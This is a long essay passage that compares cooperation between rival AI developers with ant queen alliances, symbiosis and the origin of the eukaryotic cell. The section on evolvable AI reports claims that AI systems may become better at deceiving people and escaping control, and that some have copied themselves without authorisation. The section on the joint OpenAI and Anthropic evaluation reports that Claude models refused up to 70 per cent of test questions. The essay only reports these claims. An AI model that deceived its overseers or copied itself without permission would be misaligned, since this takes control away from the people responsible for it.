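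In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether similarity itself makes models cooperate. They had nine language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, eight of the models defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity, where it did so in 70 per cent of its games, but never cooperated at 100.

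In their explanation, a player who expects a similar player to make the same choice has a selfish reason to cooperate, so the models need not care about each other. In the example of the two laboratories, each player scores 3 when both hold back. If one switches to racing and thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the other will switch too, its expected score is still 3, the average of 5 and 1. If it thinks the chance is higher, switching lowers its expected score. Similarity therefore works by changing what a player expects the other to do, unlike relatedness, which changes how much the player values the other's success.

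Rival companies are certainly similar, but Kundu and colleagues observe that theorists have usually considered such reasoning irrelevant to people and firms, because each decides separately. If OpenAI's board votes to race, that does not make Anthropic's board vote the same way, although it may provoke a response later. In the experiment, some models, including Claude, also responded to similarity scores that were only random noise, which is troubling for anyone who relies on signals of likeness.

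Copies of an AI that act as one are not necessarily better partners for others. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models the evolution of AI lineages, each with many instances that can either act in line with human interests or not. A lineage can settle on a mixture of the two when instances choose independently, but when they must all act alike, either all of them act in line with human interests or none do, and full alignment is harder to sustain.

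### What evolutionary writers have proposed

The biologist Paul Rainey considers both routes in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. He thinks a fraternal transition among humans is very improbable, because societies do not leave offspring societies that resemble them. One society may expand and replace another, but he compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain. One AI company overtaking another seems to be the same kind of event.

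An egalitarian transition between people and AI seems far easier to Rainey. If a law required everyone to carry an AI device and copy its contents onto a device for each child, person and device would pass to the next generation together, and selection could act on the pair. Rainey calls this kind of outside arrangement scaffolding, and illustrates it with an experiment on 60 small communities of red and green bacteria. The green bacteria grew faster, and took over when the experimenters chose at random which communities would found the next generation. When they instead chose the communities with the most even mixture, both colours persisted over 35 rounds, although nothing inside the communities held the two together.

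Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg have since developed the idea that humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of their work, *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, stresses that the outcome depends on how societies govern AI. Chakraborty's *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (2026) models humans and AI as mutualists, partners that both benefit, and finds their relationship most stable under moderate governance.

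Szathmáry warns that the evolution of AI could lead to a new major transition in which AI replaces or dominates humans. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish two ways in which AI systems could evolve. In the "breeder" scenario, humans choose which systems to copy, as farmers choose livestock. In the "ecosystem" scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment and undergo selection without human control. Farmers have mostly bred animals to be easier to handle, but AI developers select for intelligence. This may make systems better at deceiving people and escaping control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

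The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that evolution need not make AI selfish, because the outcome depends on which traits selection favours and on whether people decide which systems get copied. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders can judge an AI system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that some systems have already copied themselves without authorisation. Boudry is right that control over copying is the central issue, and the two sides disagree mostly about how long that control will last. In either case, AI systems are the units that evolve, and the developers are their breeders.

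Harré's work comes closest to a theory about companies. It applies multilevel selection, in which selection can act on individuals and groups at the same time, to firms that employ both people and AI. An equation by the geneticist George Price splits the change in average performance into the effect of competition between groups and the effect of competition within them. Competition within a firm may favour a manager who hoards resources, but competition between firms favours those whose staff cooperate. This helps to explain cooperation inside each laboratory, but that cooperation comes from rivalry between laboratories. Neither Harré nor the others offer a theory of how rival developers could merge.

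### Alike but unrelated

Likeness and relatedness are separate properties, so there are four possible combinations. Queller's table pairs likeness with relatedness, and so does *Evolutionary Connectionism*, which calls the two sorts of partner "like kinds" and "unlike kinds". The grid below, which shows all four combinations, is an inference from Queller's table, and applying it to companies is an analogy. For companies, "related" means that one owner gains from the success of both companies.

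| | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| **Alike** | Cells in an early embryo; copies of one model inside one company | Unrelated ant queens that found a nest together; rival AI developers |
| **Unlike** | Liver and nerve cells in one body; Google's AI laboratory and its chip designers | Mitochondrion and host cell; an AI developer and its chip supplier |

Rival developers are in the top right, with neither kinship nor a ready division of labour. An example from a model by Imas and colleagues shows how much division of labour can matter. Twelve coders who write badly produce 59.5 units of output as two firms of six, but only 57.2 as a single firm, because the larger firm loses more to coordination than it gains from size. If six of the twelve are instead writers who code badly, two mixed firms of six produce 165.3. The coders and writers are people and the numbers are invented, but by the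 same logic two similar laboratories would probably gain much less by joining than two with different strengths.

However, developers can move within the grid. According to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026), Musk has reportedly admitted that SpaceX cannot compete with its AI rivals, and Anthropic and Google now pay it billions of dollars to rent computing power. SpaceX has become more useful to its rivals as it has become less like them, and it can now profit from their growth without being related to them.

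## How long do alliances between unrelated rivals last?

Young ant queens are rivals because each needs to found a colony, and surviving colonies often rob or destroy the new nests around them. Yet in about a dozen genera, queens that could found a nest alone often join unrelated queens instead. Like rival AI developers, these queens are alike and unrelated, so neither kinship nor a ready division of labour explains their cooperation. Biologists have measured what each queen gains from cooperating and what makes the cooperation end.

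### Why queens dig in together

*Cooperation among unrelated individuals* (Bernasconi and Strassmann, 1999) reviews how unrelated ant queens start nests together. After mating in mass flights, queens drop to the ground, shed their wings and dig a burrow, alone or with others. So many land at once that a queen is unlikely to meet a relative, and genetic tests in three species confirmed that queens sharing a nest were unrelated. In most species they then seal the burrow and raise the first workers on their own body reserves, including the wing muscles they no longer need. Queens that share a nest have more reserves between them, so they can raise more workers, and sometimes sooner, than a queen alone.

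The extra workers matter because young colonies raid each other. Once a colony's first workers open the nest, they steal eggs and larvae from neighbouring nests, and colonies with more workers tend to win. Among fire ants (*Solenopsis invicta*), raiding can eliminate more than 90 per cent of new nests long before any colony produces new queens and males. Species whose queens start nests together come from several branches of the ant family tree, but they tend to have hostile neighbours close by. When experimenters released more fire ant queens in an area, the queens formed larger groups than random meetings would have produced.

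In most species the alliance ends when the first workers emerge as adults. The workers can fetch food, so the colony stops living on the queens' reserves and each queen can do without the others. The queens, who have rarely attacked each other until then, fight until only one is alive, and the losers leave no descendants.

### When joining pays and when fighting pays

The same queens can gain from cooperating one week and from killing each other the next. As an invented example, suppose a lone queen's colony survives to maturity 5 per cent of the time, and a colony founded by three queens survives 24 per cent of the time. If the three are equally likely to win the final fight, each has an 8 per cent chance of heading a mature colony. Each queen therefore has a better chance if she joins the others than if she founds a colony alone, even though at least two of the three will die.

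Now suppose the 24 per cent is the product of the chances of success at two stages. The three queens have a 40 per cent chance of raising enough workers, and a colony with enough workers then has a 60 per cent chance of surviving, however many queens it has (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24). The table compares a queen's prospects if all three remain with her prospects if the other two die.

| Invented figures | Before workers emerge | After workers emerge |
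|---|---|---|
| Colony survives with three queens | 24% | 60% |
| Colony survives with one queen | 5% | 60% |
| One queen's equal share among three | 8% | 20% |
| Her chance as the only queen | 5% | 60% |
| Gain if the other two die | −3 points | +40 points |

With three equal partners, a queen gains from the others' deaths once a one-queen colony is more than a third as likely to survive as a three-queen colony. It is only about a fifth as likely before the workers emerge, but equally likely afterwards. Three queens who shared the egg-laying peacefully would each do as well on average as if they had fought, at 20 per cent. But a queen who stayed peaceful while another attacked would get nothing, so peace is hard to sustain.

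A queen's fighting ability also affects whether she should join. If she had only a one in five chance of winning, joining would be worth 4.8 per cent and she would do better alone. Bernasconi and Strassmann conclude that selection can favour these groups when a member does better than she would alone and nobody can fully predict the winner.

### Fire ants and black garden ants

Fire ant queens that found a colony together compete long before they fight. Bernasconi and Keller (1998), in *Phenotype and individual investment in cooperative foundress associations of the fire ant*, describe a trade-off in which a queen who puts more of her reserves into the brood helps the colony survive but may weaken herself for the fight. Queens in groups lose less weight than lone queens, but this could be because each has fewer larvae to feed. To separate the two effects, the experimenters independently varied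 the number of larvae per queen and the presence of a second queen. Queens with a heavy nestmate lost less weight than lone queens regardless of brood size, so they were responding to the other queen.

Fire ant queens in groups also eat eggs, which lone queens do not. In one field experiment, groups of ten queens produced fewer workers in total than a single queen. The best group size seems to depend on the danger. When mature colonies threatened the nests, pairs of queens survived better than lone queens, but groups of four did not. When the experiments allowed for raids and for queens moving between nests, groups of four did better and pairs did not.

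Bernasconi, Krieger and Keller (1997), in *Unequal partitioning of reproduction and investment between cooperating queens*, used genetic markers to identify the mothers of the first workers in two-queen fire ant colonies. The queen that had lost less weight, and was therefore more likely to survive, also produced more of the workers. Workers do not seem to defend their mothers, since changing each queen's share of the brood did not significantly affect which queen survived.

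Alliances between black garden ant queens (*Lasius niger*) also end in fighting that only one queen survives. Between 18 and 25 per cent of new colonies have two to five unrelated queens. In the laboratory, pairs of queens raised more workers in less time than lone queens and did better in raids. In 12 of 15 pairs, one queen laid more eggs than the other, and workers gave more food to the queens that laid more. The 2021 study *Fecundity determines the outcome of founding queen associations in ants* also found that fertility decides which queen survives.

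*Colony co-founding in ants is an active process by queens* (2020) gave newly mated black garden ant queens two empty chambers and concluded that they actively group together. An earlier experiment had suggested that groups formed by accident in crowded places, because queens showed no preference between an empty chamber and an occupied one. Queens probably don't group together for protection from disease. *No evidence for social immunity in co-founding queen associations* (2017) tested 45 nests each of one, two and four queens and found no sign of a collective defence against infection.

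The benefits of joint founding vary by species and setting. In a desert harvester ant, *Messor pergandei*, laboratory colonies founded by several queens were better at raiding, but a field experiment found no advantage for joint nests. The 2021 study *Cooperation by ant queens during colony-founding perpetuates alternative forms of social organization* found that joint founding often produced larger colonies without making queens more likely to survive and raise a brood. In reply to the 1999 review, Mark Brown argued that only more field studies could establish the benefits in non-invasive ants. His caution is reasonable because much of the best evidence comes from fire ants, which have spread into new regions at very high densities.

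### Harvester ants that stay together

In some populations of the Californian harvester ant *Pogonomyrmex californicus*, unrelated queens share a colony for life. For *Cooperation among unrelated ant queens provides persistent growth and survival benefits* (2021), Ostwald, Guo and colleagues collected newly mated queens from one of these populations, assigned them at random to nests of one, two or four, and tracked their survival for ten months.

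| Queens at founding | Nests started | Colonies alive after ten months | Average day on which colonies reached 10 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3 | 184 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 102 |
| 4 | 30 | 26 | 70 |

A colony counted as alive if it had at least one living queen, which favours larger groups but accounts for only part of the difference. If each queen had independently had a lone queen's one-in-ten chance of surviving, about 19 per cent of the two-queen colonies and 34 per cent of the four-queen colonies would have lasted, but 67 and 87 per cent did. Individual queens also survived better in groups than alone.

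The ants lived in plastic nests with plenty of food and no raiders, so living in groups must have protected queens from something other than raids. Unlike most founding queens, these forage, and they foraged less as the number of workers grew. Ostwald and colleagues suggest that the lasting benefits explain why the queens tolerate one another in mature colonies, even though each produces fewer offspring than a queen in a single-queen population.

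The experiment supports that explanation but doesn't prove it, because its lone queens began with no workers, whereas a queen who killed her partners would keep the workers they had raised. To show that continued cooperation is beneficial, researchers would need to remove queens from established colonies and see whether the colonies did worse.

The queens' temperament may also matter. Over most of the species' range, queens found nests alone, and those queens are more likely to escalate a conflict when experimenters house them together. The 2016 study *The foundress's dilemma* describes a conflict between two levels of selection. An aggressive queen may win within her group, but groups with less aggression survive better. Where groups compete hard enough, selection can favour queens that rarely start fights.

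### Three alliances of AI rivals and an open letter

These biologists don't write about companies, but by analogy, an alliance of AI rivals should last as long as each member handles a common threat better with the others than without them. The workers' emergence would correspond to the point when one company could handle the threat alone.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. The common threat was a dangerous flaw that a developer's own tests might miss. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards so that the other could run its tests. OpenAI (2025) reported in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in tests for invented facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. Anthropic's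 tests found weaknesses in OpenAI's models, including some willingness to help with misuse.

OpenAI and Anthropic called their joint safety evaluation a pilot, and they remained rivals throughout. *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* (Engadget, 2025) reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools in the same month the results appeared. OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. Suspicion of this kind is what would most likely end such an alliance, because a company that can test a rival's model thoroughly can also learn from it. A developer would also have less reason to take that risk if it could find its own flaws or got most of its test ideas from outside evaluators.

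**Shared technical standards.** AI agents are systems that act for a user, for example by searching files or making purchases. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, which hosts freely available software projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation to maintain common standards for them. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Block join new Linux Foundation effort* (Bellan, 2025) describes the common threat as agents splitting into incompatible, locked-down products. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and OpenAI contributed a convention called AGENTS.md. *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants* (Campus Technology, 2025) says 40,000 software projects were using AGENTS.md. The payments company Block contributed a framework for building agents, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services joined as top-level members.

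This alliance had grown to 305 members by October 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Surpasses 300 Members in Less Than One Year* (2026). That month the foundation announced four new projects, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba, and said its total had increased from three to ten. A standard becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, so at no point would a member gain if the others disappeared. In this respect the foundation resembles the harvester ants more than the fire ants. It could still break up if one company's products became so dominant that customers would accept a private standard. But Anthropic and OpenAI gave up little by joining. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini already supported Anthropic's protocol, as SD Times' *Linux Foundation forms Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) noted, and all three companies continued to compete over models.

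American developers have also exchanged information about companies that train models on their outputs without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three American companies were exchanging such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

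Each company contributes what it sees on its own systems. This is valuable because, according to a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), the Chinese companies doing the copying spread their requests across several providers so that no single one would detect them. The advisory lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok among the targets. Reports from industry partners, who had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms, had already helped Anthropic identify who was responsible.

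The threat of copying has lasted. The American agencies date it to at least late 2024, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) describes a campaign that began in July 2026. The exchange of warnings would lose its purpose if each developer could block copying alone. It could also weaken if copiers concentrated on one company. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If copiers always want the best model, the leading developer needs warnings most, and the developers behind it might benefit when someone copies the leader cheaply.

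The alliance's membership also depends on the issue. The American agencies named Alibaba as one of the copiers in September 2026. A month later, Alibaba contributed software to the foundation that Anthropic and OpenAI had helped start.

Cooperation against cyberattacks is harder to confirm. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and many other companies signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) reported more than 100 signatories. The common threat was AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure that all of them use. But a signature on an open letter contributes little beyond the company's name. An alliance this loose is easy to join and has no obvious end point, so its survival would be weak evidence that rivals can cooperate when doing so requires them to give something up.

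### Contracts and the freedom to leave

Unlike queens, companies can make binding promises. Two developers could agree to exchange warnings for five years and set damages for whichever stopped early, which would make it costly to leave the alliance as soon as it stopped being useful. Such a contract would work only if a court could tell when a company had withheld a warning, and that might be hard to prove. Competition law also makes companies cautious about agreements with rivals. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed American bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

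The other difference is that a queen who has sealed herself into a nest can rarely leave. In *Messor pergandei*, only six of 128 marked queens moved to another colony before the workers emerged. A company can leave an alliance at any time and keep its staff, models and customers, and it usually survives if an ally abandons it. This makes joining much safer for companies than for queens.

Companies can also contribute much less than founding queens do. A queen commits all the reserves in her body, whereas the AI developers have shared some tests, software standards and evidence about suspicious accounts while competing on everything else. The slowdown that several of their leaders called for in 2026 would be a much larger commitment, because each company would have to hold back the models its business depends on.

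## How did unrelated cells become one organism?

Ant queens that found a nest together are alike, and in most species they fight once each can manage alone. The two partners that became the first eukaryotic cell were very different, and their descendants have stayed together for about two billion years. The host was an archaeon, and its partner was the bacterium that became the mitochondrion. Archaea and bacteria are the two main groups of cells without a nucleus, known together as prokaryotes.

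### The host and the bacterium

Biologists mostly agree on what the partners were. The host came from the Asgard archaea, the closest known archaeal relatives of eukaryotes. The bacterium was related to the alphaproteobacteria, many of which live inside other cells today. The order of events is much less certain, because no intermediate form survives. *Reconstructing the last common ancestor of all eukaryotes* (2024) dates the eukaryotic cell's evolution to between 1.5 and 2.5 billion years ago and says the field has no consensus on how it happened.

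Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, estimated the order of events by dating duplications in 135 gene families, 95 from archaea and 40 from bacteria. When a cell duplicates a gene by mistake, the two copies slowly accumulate differences. The number of differences, calibrated against fossils, gives an approximate date for the duplication.

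| Billion years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| 3.05–2.79 | The host's lineage splits from its closest known archaeal relatives |
| Probably by 2.7 | The host has an organised internal skeleton |
| 2.86–2.08 | Genes whose products now work in the nucleus duplicate |
| 2.37–2.13 | The bacterium's lineage splits from its closest known relatives |
| By about 2.2 | Host and bacterium live together |
| 1.80–1.67 | The last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes |

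Kay and colleagues infer the date of the merger from gene duplications, which accumulate much more readily in eukaryotes than in prokaryotes. Genes from the alphaproteobacterial partner began to duplicate about 2.2 billion years ago, which they take as a sign that the bacterium was living inside the host. By then, 85 per cent of the archaeal duplications in their sample had happened. The host therefore seems to have had a skeleton, internal membranes and the beginnings of a nucleus before it had mitochondria. This contradicts the view that energy from mitochondria made complex cells possible.

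Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, inferred the same order by a different method. They searched for the closest prokaryotic relatives of each core eukaryotic gene. Among the genes they could place reliably, Asgard archaea received half the statistical support. Alphaproteobacteria contributed little, and mostly to the mitochondrion itself. Both studies depend on which prokaryotes researchers have sequenced, and nearly all the Asgard genomes are incomplete.

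There may also have been more than two partners. *Gene ancestries reveal diverse microbial associations during eukaryogenesis* (Bernabeu, Manzano-Morales and colleagues, 2026) traces 3.9 per cent of the ancestral gene families to Myxococcota and 2.2 per cent to Planctomycetota, two other groups of bacteria, compared with 4.0 per cent to the alphaproteobacteria. Bernabeu and colleagues suggest a series of associations, and infer from branch lengths in gene trees that Planctomycetota arrived before the mitochondrion. But Tobiasson and colleagues had found that these lengths vary more than a hundredfold among mitochondrial energy genes, which presumably all arrived together, so branch length seems an unreliable guide to when genes arrived. The extra bacterial genes are real, but cells can pick up genes from their neighbours without forming a partnership.

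### Trade, parasitism or predation?

Prokaryotes very often live on one another's waste, and most accounts of the merger begin with such an exchange. *Bacteria–organelle communication in physiology and disease* (2024) summarises two of these accounts. In Lynn Margulis's account, the bacterium supplied energy and used up oxygen, which was poisonous to the host. In the hydrogen hypothesis, the host lived on hydrogen that the bacterium released.

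Recent evidence counts against the hydrogen hypothesis, under which acquiring the mitochondrion was also the first step towards the eukaryotic cell. Kay and colleagues date that acquisition to late in the process. Bernabeu and colleagues reconstructed the bacterium that became the mitochondrion and found strong support for oxygen respiration, but not for the hydrogen enzymes the hypothesis implies. Some form of trade remains plausible, since the Asgard archaea that researchers have grown depend on exchanges with bacterial partners.

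Another possibility is that the host swallowed the bacterium as food and failed to digest it. Hosts did swallow the ancestors of chloroplasts, but engulfing other cells is almost unknown among prokaryotes, and researchers have not seen any living Asgard archaeon do it. Kay and colleagues found that the eukaryotic cell's digestive compartments developed at about the time the bacterium arrived, but could not tell which came first. *Eukaryogenesis* (2026), a reply to their study, argues that a predator would not easily start trading with its prey, whereas cells that already traded would have a relationship to build on.

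The bacterium may instead have invaded as a parasite. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, consider this possible because the mitochondrion's relatives include bacteria that cause disease from inside cells. Krishnan, Zachar and colleagues (2026), in *Host-initiated microbial association leads to stable ectosymbiosis in an ecological model*, think trade is more likely. They argue that selection is unlikely to favour an infection because it harms the host. This is not a strong objection, because parasites can spread whether or not their hosts benefit. Their better argument is that trade is common among prokaryotes. But they admit that this doesn't explain why trade has produced no other known merger of two prokaryotes on this scale.

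Krishnan and colleagues also modelled how trade could lead to attachment. In their model, a host produces a waste product that slows its own growth, and a second species feeds on the waste. A mutant host then appears that can bind the second species to its surface. This leaves the mutant less surface for taking in food, but it also reduces its exposure to the waste. The mutant replaces the original host if it gains more growth from the lower exposure than it loses from taking in less food.

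In most cases, some feeders continue to live freely. Free-living feeders die out only under stricter conditions, which include the host's daughter cells perfectly inheriting the attached feeders. In an earlier model, from *Genesis of ectosymbiotic features based on commensalistic syntrophy* (2024), the feeder rather than the host evolved the ability to attach, and free-living feeders always survived. Both models cover only attachment to the host's surface, and biologists still do not know how the bacterium got inside.

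### Vertical transmission

However the association began, the bacterium could have gained at the host's expense, for example by multiplying until it damaged the host and then moving to another. Whether such behaviour benefits a symbiont depends on how it reaches new hosts. Symbionts pass from a host to its offspring in vertical transmission, and spread to unrelated hosts in horizontal transmission.

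Suppose a fraction *v* of a symbiont's descendants travels with host offspring and the rest spread horizontally. A selfish mutation adds 0.5 to horizontal spread and costs host reproduction 0.2. If an ordinary symbiont scores 1, the mutant scores

*v* × (1 − 0.2) + (1 − *v*) × (1 + 0.5) = 1.5 − 0.7*v*

The mutation pays only while this is greater than 1, which means while *v* is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

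| Fraction travelling with host offspring (*v*) | Mutant's score | Does the mutation spread? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | Yes |
| 0.71 | 1.00 | Break-even |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | No |
| 1 | 0.80 | No |

In general, the threshold is the symbiont's gain divided by the sum of that gain and the host's loss. If the host's loss from the same mutation were only 0.05, the mutation would benefit the symbiont until *v* reached 0.91. Mild harm is therefore harder to prevent than severe harm, and a symbiont loses from every harm it does to its host only if it has no way to reproduce except through the host's reproduction.

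For two companies, the counterpart of *v* would be the fraction of one company's growth that requires the other to grow too. These biologists do not draw this analogy. Rival AI developers compete for many of the same customers, so this fraction is probably close to zero for them.

Some evidence suggests that the way symbionts spread matters in nature. West and colleagues cite a comparison of bacterial lineages in which the change from parasite to mutualist was associated with the loss of horizontal transmission. But *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits* (Shapiro and Turner, 2014) describes exceptions, where the same trait can help both the host and the symbiont's horizontal spread, for example when the symbiont feeds on the host's waste. More vertical transmission can then leave the host with less benefit. The worked example instead assumes that whatever helps the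 symbiont spread harms the host.

### Competition inside the host

The example also assumes that each host contains only one type of symbiont. In a mixed population, a selfish mutant can gain without leaving the host. Suppose two lineages start in equal numbers, but the selfish one divides faster and takes 65 per cent of the places in the host's offspring. The host's reproduction again falls by 0.2. The selfish lineage scores (0.65 ÷ 0.5) × 0.8 = 1.04, so it gains even when *v* is 1. In a clonal population it would score only 0.8, because there would be no other lineage to displace.

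Leeks, dos Santos and West (2019), in *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts*, compared the effects of vertical transmission and relatedness. In their model, a symbiont divides its resources between helping the host and its own growth. If help improves the host's survival and its fertility equally, selection favours spending this share on help:

(1 + *v*) ÷ [1 + *v* + (1 − *v*)(*k* − 1)]

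Here *v* is the share of transmission that is vertical, and *k* is the number of symbionts that colonise each new host. The table gives results from this formula.

| Symbionts colonising each host (*k*) | *v* = 1 | *v* = 0.9 | *v* = 0.5 | *v* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 68% | 25% | 10% |

The figure of 100 per cent is unrealistic, since a symbiont that spent nothing on growth would die out, but the comparison between rows is useful. If a single symbiont colonises each host, all its descendants there are clones, so the way it arrived doesn't affect how much they help the host. If ten colonise each host, even a small amount of horizontal transmission greatly reduces that help.

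Leeks and colleagues conclude that relatedness among the symbionts usually matters more than the transmission route, which matters mainly because it affects relatedness. This follows partly from the kind of selfishness they modelled. Their symbionts can outgrow their neighbours but cannot damage the host to spread horizontally, which is what the mutant in the first example does. A clonal population prevents competition inside the host, but only vertical transmission stops symbionts from profiting by abandoning it.

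Clonal symbionts help their hosts more, but *Microbial warfare and the evolution of symbiosis* (2022) repeats the biologist Steven Frank's warning that selection need not favour hosts that keep their symbionts clonal. A host gains nothing now from cooperation that its descendants' symbionts might evolve later, so West and colleagues argue that keeping symbionts clonal must also have an immediate benefit. Leaf-cutter ants, for example, remove foreign fungus from the fungus gardens they feed on, which benefits them at once because incompatible strains reduce the harvest. Over many generations, this also brings the interests of ants and fungus closer together.

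### Inheritance from one parent

Sex could bring rival lineages back together, because the cell formed when an egg and a sperm fuse could receive unrelated mitochondria from both parents. A lineage that divided quickly but supplied little energy might then displace a more useful one, as in the mixed host. This rarely happens in most animals and plants, because offspring inherit mitochondria from only one parent, usually the mother.

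According to Bourke, inheriting organelles (the specialised structures inside a cell) from only one parent resolved the conflict between their genes and those of the nucleus. This kind of inheritance may have become important very early. Szathmáry places a simple form of sex, in which cells fused and split again, before the mitochondrion arrived. If so, different lineages of the new symbiont could have ended up together inside fused cells almost from the start.

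### Younger partnerships

The mitochondrion is too old to show clearly which of these conditions came first. A few younger partnerships give better evidence, and researchers have watched others begin in the laboratory.

*Paulinella chromatophora* is a freshwater amoeba with one or two green bodies that carry out photosynthesis. These bodies descend from a cyanobacterium (a photosynthetic bacterium) that entered the amoeba's ancestors roughly 100 million years ago. Plants and algae got their chloroplasts in a separate event more than a billion years ago. The green bodies divide in step with the amoeba, and neither partner can live alone. West and colleagues count this partnership as a completed major transition.

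The marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* contains another former cyanobacterium, which converts nitrogen gas into a form the alga can use and receives carbon compounds in return. In 2024, Coale and colleagues reported that it imports many proteins made by the alga, and biologists now recognise it as an organelle, the nitroplast. It is the fourth organelle known to have come directly from a bacterium, according to *Living together* (2026).

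*Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* reports that the nitroplast and its host alga have evolved together for about 91 million years. Each alga has a single nitroplast, which divides in coordination with the cell and passes to its offspring. The nitroplast has lost the genes for photosynthesis, yet the alga can lose its nitroplast in culture if researchers supply nitrogen compounds. The symbiont came to depend on the host before the host fully depended on it. *Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A* (2024) more cautiously calls the nitroplast an early-stage organelle and notes that the evidence comes from only one of up to eight proposed sublineages.

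Dependence has sometimes evolved much faster in the laboratory. In 1966, Kwang Jeon found that bacteria had infected a culture of *Amoeba proteus* and were killing many of the amoebae. He kept the survivors, and by 1972 their descendants could no longer live without the bacteria. The case shows that a harmful infection can become necessary to its host, which makes a parasitic origin for the mitochondrion more credible. It also shows that a host can come to need a symbiont that never benefited it.

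Other researchers have built partnerships deliberately. In 2018, Angad Mehta and colleagues put the bacterium *E. coli* into yeast cells that could not respire. They had engineered the bacteria to release energy-carrying molecules to the yeast and to depend on it for a vitamin. The combined cells grew for more than 40 doublings. In 2024, Gabriel Giger and colleagues injected bacteria into a fungus that did not normally contain them. Some bacteria got into the fungus's spores and so into its offspring, but the spores with bacteria germinated poorly. The researchers then bred only from those spores, and germination improved over successive rounds.

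| Partnership | Began | How the symbiont reaches new hosts | Can the host live without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrion | About 2.2 billion years ago | Host's offspring, usually from one parent | Almost never |
| *Paulinella* | Roughly 100 million years ago | Daughter cells | No |
| Nitroplast | About 91 million years ago | Daughter cells | Yes, if supplied with nitrogen |
| Jeon's amoebae | 1966 | Daughter cells | Not after a few years |
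| *E. coli* in yeast | 2018 | Daughter cells | Yes, on ordinary sugar |
| Bacteria in a fungus | 2024 | Spores | Yes |

Vertical transmission is present in every row, including the newest partnerships, so it seems to be an early condition. The host's dependence can come early or late in the sequence. It took a few years in Jeon's amoebae and is still incomplete in the nitroplast. Coordinated division appears only in the old partnerships, which suggests that it evolves later. The two engineered cases are weaker evidence about order because the experimenters supplied some of the conditions. Giger's team, for example, favoured hosts that kept their bacteria. In nature, the bacteria would have to be useful for those hosts to be favoured.

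### What theory has added

In 2015, West and colleagues had no formal theory of mergers between species, but they expected no conflict between vertically transmitted clonal symbionts, because such symbionts can spread only by helping their host reproduce. Leeks and colleagues' model supplied part of that theory, and Lynch and colleagues have since supplied more, with less encouraging results.

They model hosts and symbionts that already cannot live apart. Mutations keep arising in the symbionts, as they do in the cells of a body. Inside each host, selection favours mutants that take more from it. Among hosts, selection favours those with helpful symbionts. Selection is more reliable in large populations, because in small ones chance often decides which mutations spread. The outcome therefore depends on the number of hosts (*N*) and the number of symbionts in each (*K*). Symbionts evolve to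 help only if

*N* > β(2*Nm* + *K*) ÷ α

Here α measures how much a small increase in help benefits the host, β measures how much a symbiont gains by withholding help, and *m* is the chance that a host takes in an outside symbiont each generation.

Suppose α and β are equal and each host contains 1,000 symbionts. With purely vertical transmission, helpful symbionts evolve if there are more than 1,000 hosts. If a quarter of the hosts take in one outside symbiont per generation, more than 2,000 hosts are needed. If half of them do, no number of hosts is enough, even though each outsider is one among a thousand symbionts.

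Lynch and colleagues also found that host and symbiont often reach a stalemate in which each has evolved to take more from the other and the host is no better off than before. They doubt that even the mitochondrion gave its host an energy advantage, since eukaryotic cells have a lower capacity to produce new living material. If they are right, partners can stay together permanently because neither can leave, even if neither has gained.

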